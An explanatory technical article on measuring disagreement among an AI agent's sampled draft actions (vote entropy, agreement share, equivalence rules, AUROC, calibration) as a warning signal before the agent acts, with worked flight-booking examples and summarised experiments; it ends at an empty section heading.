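# Disagreement among sampled action plans as an uncertainty signal before an AI agent acts

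## What does it mean for an agent to check its own drafts for disagreement?

In an AI agent, a language model picks an action, such as a web search or a change to a booking, and the software around the model carries it out. Language models produce their words partly at random, so the same model can write different actions for the same situation. Before acting, an agent can draft its next action several times and compare the drafts. It goes ahead if they match, but treats any difference as a sign of uncertainty and can then pause, gather information or hand the decision to a person.

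Suppose a traveller tells a travel agent of this kind to "move my flight to a later one", and the software requests five drafts of the next action from the model. Three would change the booking to flight F212, and one would change it to F218. In the fifth, the agent leaves the booking alone and asks the traveller which flight they want. The software hasn't executed any of the drafts, so the traveller still has the original seat and has paid no change fee. If it had executed the first draft without requesting others, the traveller would most likely be on F212, and nobody would know that the model could have produced a different action.

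The drafts show only that this model, given this request, can produce more than one action. They don't prove F212 wrong, and it may be the next flight out and exactly what the traveller had in mind. The disagreement matters here because changing a booking is a state-changing action, one that alters something outside the agent and may be expensive to undo.

### The agent loop

The check fits into a cycle that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Agents in general follow the same outline. The software first assembles a prompt, a single text that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (for the travel agent, perhaps a "change booking" tool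 and the flight number). If the model produces a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model writes a message to the user, which can be an answer or a follow-up question. One request may take hundreds of tool calls.

The model only writes the call, and other software executes it. Until the call is executed, it is just text that the software can discard, losing only the computation used to write it. A draft action is a call or message that has not yet been executed or sent. Each decision in the cycle is a step, and the sequence of steps from the request to the end of the task is a run (many papers say "trajectory").

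### Why one model writes different drafts

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread: each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. If two candidate flight numbers have scores that differ by 1, and all other tokens are ignored, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so a small difference early in a draft ("the next departure" or "an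 evening departure") can lead to a different booking.

Experimenters commonly fix the temperature, often at 0.7, but some commercial models don't let users do this. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature a user sets. An error message quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that a small GPT-5 model rejected every value except the default of 1. Operators of such models can still request several drafts, but they have to accept whatever variation the provider's settings produce.

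A model can take several different sequences of actions when it repeats the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, using a search tool and a tool for fetching documents. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from more than one passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least, averaging 2.3 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B varied most, averaging 4.2. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar range of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences per ten runs on other tool-calling tasks. The tools in that experiment always returned the same output for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Live tools, whose results change from hour to hour, would presumably add more.

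### A step, a plan on paper or a whole run

An agent can look for disagreement at three scales, the smallest of which is the next step. The software sends the same prompt to the model five times, collects five draft actions and executes none of them, as in the flight example. This is possible whatever the tools do, but it reveals only what the model would do next. If all five drafts are searches for later flights, they agree completely, and the split between F212 and F218 appears only when the software repeats the check a step or two later.

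Alternatively, the model can write out a whole plan without executing any of it: search for later flights, select F212, change the booking, pay the fee, send a confirmation. Comparing five such plans can reveal a disagreement several steps ahead. This too is always possible before acting, but the later steps of a plan depend on guesses about what the tools will return. For example, the model may write a plan that selects F212 before any search has shown that F212 has a free seat.

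Repeating a whole run means executing everything, including tool calls, several times from the same starting point. Mehta used this method and notes that it is valid only if the tools are stateless, so that no run changes what the next one finds. That is true of searching a fixed set of documents but not of writing to a shared database. The travel agent's first run, for example, moves the traveller to F212, so the second run starts from a booking on F212, where "a later one" means a flight later than F212. Five runs could push the traveller back five times and charge five fees. Giving each run its own copy of the environment avoids this problem. That is often practical for a folder of code but rarely for an airline's live reservation system.

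Results from repeated runs show how an agent's behaviour varies when it is free to act again and again, and they bear only indirectly on a check that has to finish before the first irreversible action. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that whole runs also mix the model's own uncertainty with the randomness of the environment. Drafts of one step, all written from the same prompt, vary only because of the model's uncertainty.

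### From votes to warnings

Combining predictions from several models is older than language models. Leo Breiman's "bagging", published in 1996, trained many versions of a predictor on resampled data and combined their predictions, which often beat a single predictor. Later work on ensembles of neural networks also looked at the spread of the predictions, treating disagreement among separately trained networks as a reason to be cautious about an input. Lin and colleagues give the standard mathematical form, in which the total uncertainty of an ensemble equals the average uncertainty of its members plus a term for how much they disagree. The second term reflects missing knowledge, which more data could in principle supply.

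An agent that drafts its action five times has only one model, so the analogy is loose. With a single member, the disagreement term is zero by definition, and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to noise or ambiguity in the task, even when the real cause is something the model doesn't know. The spread of the drafts therefore mixes both causes. In the flight example the request is vague, but five drafts could vary just as much over a clear request if the model didn't know the timetable.

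Self-consistency extended the idea from many models to many samples of one model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model reason through the same problem up to 40 times with random sampling and kept the most common final answer. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles because it didn't subtract the last 15, while two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 by different arithmetic. The intuition is that correct solutions tend to agree on one answer more often than mistaken ones do. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

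Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples backing the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested reading low agreement as a sign of low confidence. This finding matters more here than the vote because the samples used to choose an answer can also help the user judge how far to trust it.

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a number but unreliable when it is a sentence, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to deal with this. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, produces "Paris" with probability 0.5,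 "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy is a measure of spread that is zero when all the answers match. Here it is 0.94 if the three answers are treated as different, and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged, which much better reflects how unsure the model is.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to detect what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions were identical. They state that the detector does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

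The wording problem is worse for agents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, applied the vote to single steps, sampling several candidate actions and counting exact matches. For computer commands, five samples produced no majority action 86% of the time, and voting over ten samples raised the success rate only from 27.1% to 28.7%. Some of the disagreement was spurious. For example, "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl" are the same command with the letters in a different order. Any comparison of drafts therefore needs an equivalence rule for when two differently written drafts count as the same action.

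Voting and warning also lead to different actions. In the flight example, a vote picks F212, which three of the five drafts chose, and the software changes the booking. The draft that asked the traveller a question loses, although it may well have been the best of the five. Given the same drafts, a warning system holds back the booking change. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, see this as part of a wider shift in research on uncertainty, from scoring finished outputs to using uncertainty to steer a system while it is working.

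Two other methods can signal uncertainty before an agent acts, and both take less computation than comparing drafts. With stated confidence, the model adds a short answer giving a probability or score for its own choice, which is useful only if that number tracks actual success. With single-pass critique, one extra model call reviews a proposed plan before the software executes it, which works only if the model can spot flaws in a plan it may have written itself. Comparing drafts doesn't require the model to judge its own work, but the model has to generate several drafts instead of one.

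### AUROC, calibration and coverage

Three measures recur in tests of all these signals, and they answer different questions.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a signal ranks cases. It is the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, suppose an agent makes five decisions and writes five drafts for each, and the signal is the agreement share (the fraction of drafts that match the most common draft), with a lower share meaning higher risk. Two decisions fail, with shares of 40% and 100%, and three succeed, with shares of 80%, 100% and 100%. The failure at 40% looks riskier than all three successes. The failure at 100%, where every draft shared the same mistake, ties with two successes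 and looks less risky than the third. That gives 4 points from six pairs, an AUROC of 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, and 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

A confidence score is calibrated if each value matches the success rate of the cases that receive it, so 80% of cases scored 0.8 succeed. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts cases into bins by score and averages the gap between score and success rate, weighting each bin by its size. If 100 actions scored at 0.9 succeed 70 times and 100 actions scored at 0.6 succeed 60 times, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1. Lin and colleagues note that a calibrated score can still be useless for telling successes from failures. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and scores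 every one at 0.8 has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. A signal can also rank cases well without its values being accurate probabilities. If three of five drafts choose F212, that agreement does not by itself make F212 60% likely to be right.

It also matters whether "success" refers to a step or to a run, because calibrated scores for single steps do not guarantee a calibrated score for the whole task. Lin and colleagues construct a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated for both. Multiplying the scores gives the run a 25% chance of success. But if both steps require the same face of a single coin toss, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if they require opposite faces, it never succeeds.

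Coverage is the share of cases in which the system proceeds instead of holding back. It belongs next to an error rate, because an agent that never acts makes no mistakes. When Mehta let GPT-5 answer only if three runs out of three agreed, 88.1% of its answers were correct, up from 79.6% for single runs on all the questions, but it answered just 55.2% of them. For the remaining 44.8%, somebody or something else had to find the answer. (In the literature on conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers, "coverage" means something else: how often the set contains the right one.)

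## How is disagreement between drafted actions measured?

The software groups drafts that count as the same action, then computes a number from the group sizes. The five flight drafts form three groups, with three drafts for F212, one for F218 and one for asking the traveller.

### Agreement share, margin and vote entropy

The largest group holds three of the five drafts, so the agreement share is 0.6. The margin is the lead of the largest group over the second largest, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Vote entropy takes every group into account. If p1, p2 and so on are the fractions of drafts in each group, then

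H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

The entropy grows as the drafts spread across more actions or more evenly among them. For the flight drafts it is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.37 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, as in the capital-of-France example, which gives 0.95 for the same drafts.

Five drafts can split in only seven ways:

| Group sizes | Agreement share | Margin | Vote entropy (bits) |
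|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 |

Agreement share is the same for a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split, but margin and entropy rank the two in opposite orders. The 3–2 split is more uncertain by margin because the runner-up is close behind, while the 3–1–1 split is more uncertain by entropy because the drafts contain more alternatives. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of drafts, from 2.32 bits for five to 3.32 for ten, so an entropy threshold chosen for five drafts doesn't carry over to ten.

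If the provider reveals token probabilities, the software can weight each group by the probability the model gave to its drafts instead of counting them. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared the two methods on eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Each model drafted its tool calls ten times for each request, taken from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. On the four main types of request combined, both methods had an AUROC of 0.72. Counting therefore worked almost as well as weighting, and it can also be used with the strongest models, whose providers tend to withhold token probabilities.

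For whole runs, Mehta also uses pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that match. Of the ten possible pairs of flight drafts, only the three within the F212 group match, so agreement is 0.3. Calculating it at each step shows where runs diverge. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement was 0.38 at the first step and 0.13 by the third, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was still 0.74 at the second.

### When do two drafts count as the same action?

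Suppose the software compares only tool names and treats "ask the user" as a separate category. The F212 and F218 drafts then count as the same action, because both call the "change booking" tool. Changing only the equivalence rule raises the agreement share from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the entropy from 1.37 bits to 0.72.

Merging groups can never lower the agreement share or raise the entropy, so a looser matching rule always makes the model look at least as decided on both measures. The margin can rise or fall. For example, merging the two single drafts in a 3–1–1 split cuts it from 0.4 to 0.2. Entropy also splits into a part from tool names and a part from arguments. Of the 1.37 bits, 0.72 come from the choice between changing the booking and asking, and the remaining 0.65 from the choice of flight among the drafts that change it. Software that records both parts can distinguish disagreement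 about what to do from disagreement about which flight to pick.

A rule also has to sort the drafts into groups that don't overlap. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, states formally that the relation must be symmetric and transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Tolerances easily break this requirement. If departures within 30 minutes of each other count as the same, 18:00 matches 18:25 and 18:25 matches 18:50, but 18:00 doesn't match 18:50. The groups then depend on the order in which the software compares the drafts. Fixed time slots avoid the problem, but they separate two flights that leave a minute apart on either side of a boundary.

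**Exact match** is the strictest rule: it groups two drafts only if their text is identical. It usually compares only the actions, not any reasoning the model wrote first, so two drafts that pick F212 for incompatible reasons still match. It also separates drafts that would do the same thing. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the samples differed only in whether a list of event types began with a single or a double quotation mark, which makes no difference to the program that runs the call.

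The rule must also cover drafts that aren't valid actions. If four drafts choose F212 and the fifth is garbled, the agreement share is 0.8 when the garbled draft counts as dissent and 1.0 when the software drops it. Dropping it is safe insofar as a garbled call can't be executed, but it hides a sign that the model is having trouble producing a valid action.

The software can **normalise the text** of drafts, removing superficial differences before it compares them. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes removing differences in capitals, punctuation and minor formatting from a web-search agent's final answers, then grouping the answers by meaning. This is reasonable for sentences but risky for commands. In a Unix shell, "ls -s" prints the sizes of files and "ls -S" sorts the files by size, so a rule that ignores capitals would treat two different commands as the same.

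Parsing each call into its parts is safer. Ye and colleagues convert calls to syntax trees, so the order of named arguments and the style of quotation marks don't matter. Compared with exact match, this improved the AUROC in eight of ten sets of requests, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. After parsing a call, software can also compare each argument by its own rule. For a payment, it could compare the amount and recipient exactly and ignore the wording of the attached message.

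Disagreement can be measured on tool names alone, ignoring the arguments, which can make sense when the hard part is choosing the tool. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for simulated online-shop tasks, such as setting up a promotion, with a library of 1,000 tools. The agent follows a written plan. At each step it samples ten complete calls, computes the entropy of their tool names, and executes one of the calls to the most common tool.

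If the task fails, the agent returns to the step with the highest entropy, substitutes another tool from the drafts, and continues from there. It can go back because the simulator can rewind. With Claude Sonnet 4, this method completed 54.0% of the tasks, against 44.7% for Reflexion, in which the agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and tries again. The agent uses entropy to choose where to retry after a failure, not to stop itself before it acts.

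Counting tool names works for these tasks because the arguments mostly come directly from the user's request or from the output of an earlier tool. It would work badly for the travel agent, because all five drafts could call "change booking" with different flights and the entropy of the tool names would still be zero.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers that imply each other, works poorly for tool calls. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a small language model trained to judge implication examines each pair of answers, and two answers share a group if it gives more than 50% probability to the implication in both directions. When Ye and colleagues tried the method on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.60, against 0.75 for exact match, and the pairwise comparisons added hours of processing. They conclude that implication is the wrong test for tool calls. Two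 calls are equivalent if they invoke the same tools with equivalent arguments, which a model trained on ordinary sentences is poorly suited to judge.

Even a perfect comparison of tools and arguments can misjudge whether two actions are equivalent. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, and that whether two browsing actions are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. The same is true of flights, since airlines often sell seats on one aircraft under two flight numbers. Booking under either number is the same action for a traveller who only wants to get home, but the choice may matter to someone collecting points with one of the airlines.

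The online-shop experiment suggests that large tool libraries often contain tools with different names that produce equivalent output. Wei and colleagues examined 68 cases in which retrying at an uncertain step rescued a failed task. In 51.5% of them, the tool that worked had a different name from the one in the reference solution but produced equivalent output. A rule based on names would have counted each of these pairs as a disagreement.

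If two drafted actions only read information, the software can check whether they are equivalent by executing both and comparing the results. If they change state, it can do this only in a copy of the environment. A language model can also judge whether two drafts serve the same goal. This is more flexible, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models struggle to judge consistency when they can observe only part of the situation. When it is unclear whether state-changing actions match, a strict rule is usually safer, because treating equivalent drafts as different causes an unnecessary pause, while treating different drafts as equivalent can let the agent make the wrong booking.

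### Scoring drafts instead of counting them

Soft Self-Consistency, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, doesn't need the equivalence rule. It samples several actions as before, but gives each a continuous score based on its token probabilities and selects the action with the highest score. This addresses a problem with voting, which is that several different actions can be valid at the same step, so votes scatter even when the model is doing well. For shell commands and a text game about household chores, the score is the average token probability. For an online-shopping task, it is the lowest token probability in the sequence, so one improbable token gives the whole action a low score.

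The table gives the success rates for CodeLlama-34B, an open-weight model that is now old.

| Method | Shell commands | Online shopping | Household game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 27.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Exact-match vote, 10 samples | 28.7% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Soft Self-Consistency, 5 samples | 28.2% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| Soft Self-Consistency, 10 samples | 30.0% | 24.6% | 25.2% |

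The gain on shell commands is smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions of the experiment, which was 2 to 3 percentage points. The gain on shopping is larger, but it doesn't come only from replacing votes with scores. Voting could choose only the product, and a single greedy run then chose its colour and size. For a request for natural-looking hair extensions, this procedure bought the right product in the default pink. Soft Self-Consistency scored complete purchases, so it could prefer a brown one.

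The method needs token probabilities, which GPT-4 didn't supply consistently. Wang and colleagues therefore had a smaller open-weight model score GPT-4's drafts, and this still beat voting by 4 percentage points on shopping tasks.

Scoring has a clear advantage over exact-match voting for choosing an action, but it is less obviously useful as a warning. A high score means that the model found one particular action likely, and does not measure how far the other drafts differ from it. The experiments also show that settings with higher success rates do not necessarily give better warnings. On shell commands, their scores tended to be worse at separating successes from failures (a correlation of −0.55 between success rate and AUROC), and on shopping there was no significant relationship.

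### Disagreement between robot movements

A robot arm's next action may be "12.3 millimetres to the right", and two drafts will almost never match exactly. The natural measure is then distance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, used one in AtVLA, a model that turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. It drafts four short sequences of movements, each from different random noise. For every movement the robot is about to execute, and for every direction in space, the software computes the standard deviation across the four drafts:

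s = √( Σ (x − m)² / (K − 1) )

Here x is the movement in one draft, m is the mean over the drafts, and K is the number of drafts. The uncertainty score is the average of all these standard deviations.

Suppose four drafts move the gripper 10, 10, 12 and 12 millimetres to the right. Their standard deviation is about 1.2 millimetres, and the average movement is harmless. If two drafts instead go 50 millimetres left around a cup and two go 50 millimetres right, the average movement hits the cup, and the standard deviation rises to 58 millimetres. AtVLA executes the average only if the disagreement score is below a threshold. Otherwise, at about 30% of planning steps, it enlarges the relevant part of the image and plans the movement again. Cui and colleagues chose the threshold on held-out demonstrations, based on how well the score predicted the improvement from replanning with the enlarged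 image.

The full system raised success on real-world tasks from 46.5% to 69.0%, but it also changed how the model encodes images, so the gain can't be credited to the disagreement measure alone.

Standard deviation removes the need to decide when two movements are "the same", but it can be high even when every draft is acceptable. For example, some drafts may move past the cup on the left and others on the right. AtVLA's score also covers only changes of position, so it would show no disagreement among four drafts that agree on where to move but disagree on whether to open the gripper. Comparing tool names without their arguments misses disagreement in the same way.

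### How much can five drafts show?

Suppose all five drafts choose F212. If the model would choose something else in a fraction d of a very large number of drafts, the chance that five independent drafts all choose F212 is (1 − d)^5. When d is 45%, this chance is about 5%, so five matching drafts can't rule out values of d up to 45% at 95% confidence, though they don't show that d is likely to be that high. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 299 matching drafts.

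Mehta's more general bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, also covers cases where the drafts don't all match. The observed agreement share is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2k) of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of runs. The table compares the two bounds at 95% confidence.

| Number of drafts | Highest dissent rate compatible with a full match | Hoeffding margin of error |
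|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.30 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.08 |

Mehta acknowledges that the Hoeffding bound is uninformative at three runs, since three matching runs guarantee only that the true agreement share is at least 0.22. Mehta considers the bound informative from about 20 runs. That is slightly optimistic, because the proof assumes the leading action is fixed in advance, whereas the software identifies it from the same votes. With many possible actions, the true margin of error may be wider.

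The uncertainty is just as large when the drafts differ. If three of five drafts choose F212, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of choosing it runs from 15% to 95%.

Small samples also tend to make the model look more decided than it is. Suppose the model is evenly split between F212 and F218. Five drafts can't divide evenly, so the agreement share is always at least 0.6, and it averages 0.69 instead of 0.5. Measured entropy tends to be too low. If a model picks one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but five drafts all match in 59% of cases, and the measured entropy averages only 0.32 bits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* reports the same bias in two common approximations of semantic entropy and describes a 2026 method that corrects it using an estimate of how many different meanings are possible.

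All these calculations assume that the drafts are independent. Besides using stateless tools, Mehta sent a separate request with a fresh random seed for every run. If the model instead lists five options in a single response, they aren't independent, because each option depends on the ones before it. The model may repeat earlier options or avoid them, and either way the count doesn't estimate how often it would choose each action in separate requests.

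A small sample can still help to rank decisions by risk, since ranking doesn't require an accurate estimate for each one. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 30, the AUROC rose by only about 0.01 to 0.03, and it didn't improve further with 40. Wei and colleagues saw a larger effect, with success rising from 29% with one sample per step to 60% with 20. But more samples also gave their agent more alternative tools to try, so better measurement explains only part of that gain.

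Where token probabilities are available, software can sometimes avoid sampling error. Wei and colleagues numbered the candidate tools and read the probability of each number directly from Qwen2.5-7B. The version using these probabilities completed 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.3% for the version that estimated entropy from ten samples. Reading probabilities is practical for a list of up to 100 candidate tools, but not for every possible combination of tool and arguments.

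### Temperature and other sampling settings

The amount of disagreement depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model. For the two candidate flight numbers whose scores differ by 1, five drafts all contain the same flight number 21% of the time at a temperature of 1, 53% of the time at 0.5, and 10% of the time at 2, although the model's underlying scores are identical. The meaning of an agreement share of 0.8 therefore depends on the temperature, and a threshold chosen at one temperature doesn't apply at another.

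Ye and colleagues measured how temperature affects the usefulness of the signal. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09, presumably because the drafts became too similar to reflect the model's uncertainty. Raising it to 1.5 improved the AUROC by up to 0.04 on requests that the available tools could satisfy. It hardly helped on sets that also included requests no tool could satisfy, and temperatures of 2 or 3 often undid the gains. Too much randomness adds disagreement that has little to do with how hard the decision is. These were small models writing single calls, so the best temperature for a large model on a long task may differ.

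An agent can act differently across runs even at a temperature of zero. In a small test by Mehta, with 20 questions run five times each at that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 distinct sequences per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3, slightly more than its 2.1 at a temperature of 0.3. One likely cause is that servers process many requests together, which can change how they round numbers and therefore which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

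The opposite problem, false agreement, is more dangerous for a disagreement check. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7, more than 99% of the runs had identical action sequences. The cause was the cloud service, not unusual confidence in the model. The service didn't fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p, a second control on randomness. Top-p limits each draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total. This normally reduces variety, but on this service, setting top-p to 0.95 turned on proper sampling, and the average rose to 3.2 distinct sequences per ten runs.

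If an operator had added a disagreement check to the original configuration, the drafts would have agreed on nearly every action, right or wrong, and the check would have let it through. An operator can test for this fault by sending the agent a request with several equally good answers, such as "book me any flight tomorrow", and checking that the drafts differ.

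## Does disagreement predict that the agent will fail?

When an agent runs the same task several times, disagreement between the runs predicts failure moderately well. But a check before acting usually has to be made before whole runs can finish, so it can compare only drafts of the next action. Disagreement among those drafts gives some warning that the next tool call is wrong, but in the few experiments so far it has predicted failure of the whole task little better than guessing.

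### Ten runs of the same question

The most detailed evidence on repeated runs comes from Mehta's experiment with HotpotQA, in which four models answered 200 questions ten times each. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight as distractions. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it.

The models were more accurate on questions where their runs followed similar paths. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where ten runs produced one or two distinct action sequences, and 41% to 65% where they produced four or more.

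| Model | Accuracy, all questions | At most 2 sequences | 4 or more sequences | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

The AUROC here measures how well disagreement predicts that the majority answer is wrong. Mehta reports the best-performing measure for each model, which makes the scores slightly optimistic. For Gemini, that was the number of distinct action sequences. For the other three models, it was the entropy of the final answers, so their scores reflect disagreement among answers rather than actions.

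An AUROC of 0.62 is weak in practice. Mehta flagged Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers when answer entropy was above 0.5. This caught 64% of the wrong answers, but only 24% of the flagged answers were wrong. About 18.5% of all the model's answers were wrong, so flagging at random would have been correct almost as often. For Gemini, Mehta flagged answers when there were more than four sequences. This caught 54% of the wrong answers, and 72% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with about 28% of all Gemini's answers.

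Successful runs agree with each other more often than failed ones do, which is the assumption behind self-consistency. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, measured this in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. They used a separate language model to classify whether pairs of runs reached the same outcome. It classified 95% of pairs as matching when both runs succeeded, but only 40% when both failed.

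### Does disagreement only show that a question is hard?

Hard questions may cause both varied behaviour and wrong answers, in which case disagreement would indicate only that a question is hard. To test this, Mehta grouped the questions by the four models' combined accuracy: easy (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) and hard (below 40%). The table shows each model's accuracy on questions with at most two sequences minus its accuracy on questions with four or more, in percentage points.

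| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132) | −0.5 | +6.8 | +11.2 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.4 | +15.0 | +6.7 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.8 | +8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |

Most of these gaps are much smaller than the overall gaps, which ranged from 18 points for Llama to 45 for Gemini. Some are also based on very few questions. GPT-5 produced four or more sequences on only eight easy questions.

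On hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they behaved consistently, partly because they often repeated the same wrong answer and partly because the scoring was strict. For example, the scorer rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta instead scored answers by their word overlap with the reference, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate on hard questions when they behaved consistently.

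Mehta also calculated the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy with difficulty held constant. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Controlling for difficulty therefore weakens the correlation for most models and eliminates it for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to explain. That is plausible, but there is still no evidence that disagreement helps predict accuracy beyond what difficulty predicts for Claude, the most accurate model in the experiment.

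The control for difficulty is probably a little too strict. Each model's own answers count towards the difficulty score, so holding difficulty constant also removes part of the effect being tested.

A warning is useful to an operator who doesn't know in advance how hard a request is, even if the warning reflects only that difficulty. But a signal that mostly reflects difficulty helps most when requests range from trivial to very hard. It would help less for a travel-booking agent that handles only simple changes.

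### Why did filtering work better than voting?

Mehta repeatedly drew three of the ten runs for each question to compare majority voting with filtering, in which the agent answers only if its runs agree.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | When all three agree | Coverage when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
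| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Even with all ten runs, it added only 4.4 points for Llama and made Gemini slightly worse. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

A vote corrects a mistake only if the right answer is the most common one. That is often true of arithmetic, where separate slips tend to produce different wrong numbers. But an agent that searches for the wrong person early on bases every later step on that search, and other runs may well make the same mistake. Mehta argues that such systematic errors explain why voting helps agents so little. Filtering can work even when the right answer isn't the most common, as long as wrong answers are unanimous less often than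 right ones.

The accuracy figures understate the drawback of filtering because they exclude the questions it holds back. For every 100 questions, three GPT-5 runs agree on about 55, and the shared answer is right for 49 of them and wrong for 6 or 7. Of the 45 questions held back, a single run would have answered about 31 correctly and 14 incorrectly. The filter stops two-thirds of the errors but holds back more than two correct answers for each error it stops.

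Gemini gained almost nothing from filtering by answers, although its action sequences were the best predictor of failure in the experiment. It produced at most two different sequences on 61% of questions, and it answered 86.5% of those correctly. Filtering by action sequences would therefore have worked about as well for Gemini as filtering by answers did for the other models, though counting the sequences took ten runs rather than three. Operators can't assume that a measure that works for one model will work for another.

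The share of runs that agreed was also imperfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error ranging from 0.09 for Llama to 0.17 for Gemini.

### Do the results hold for other kinds of task?

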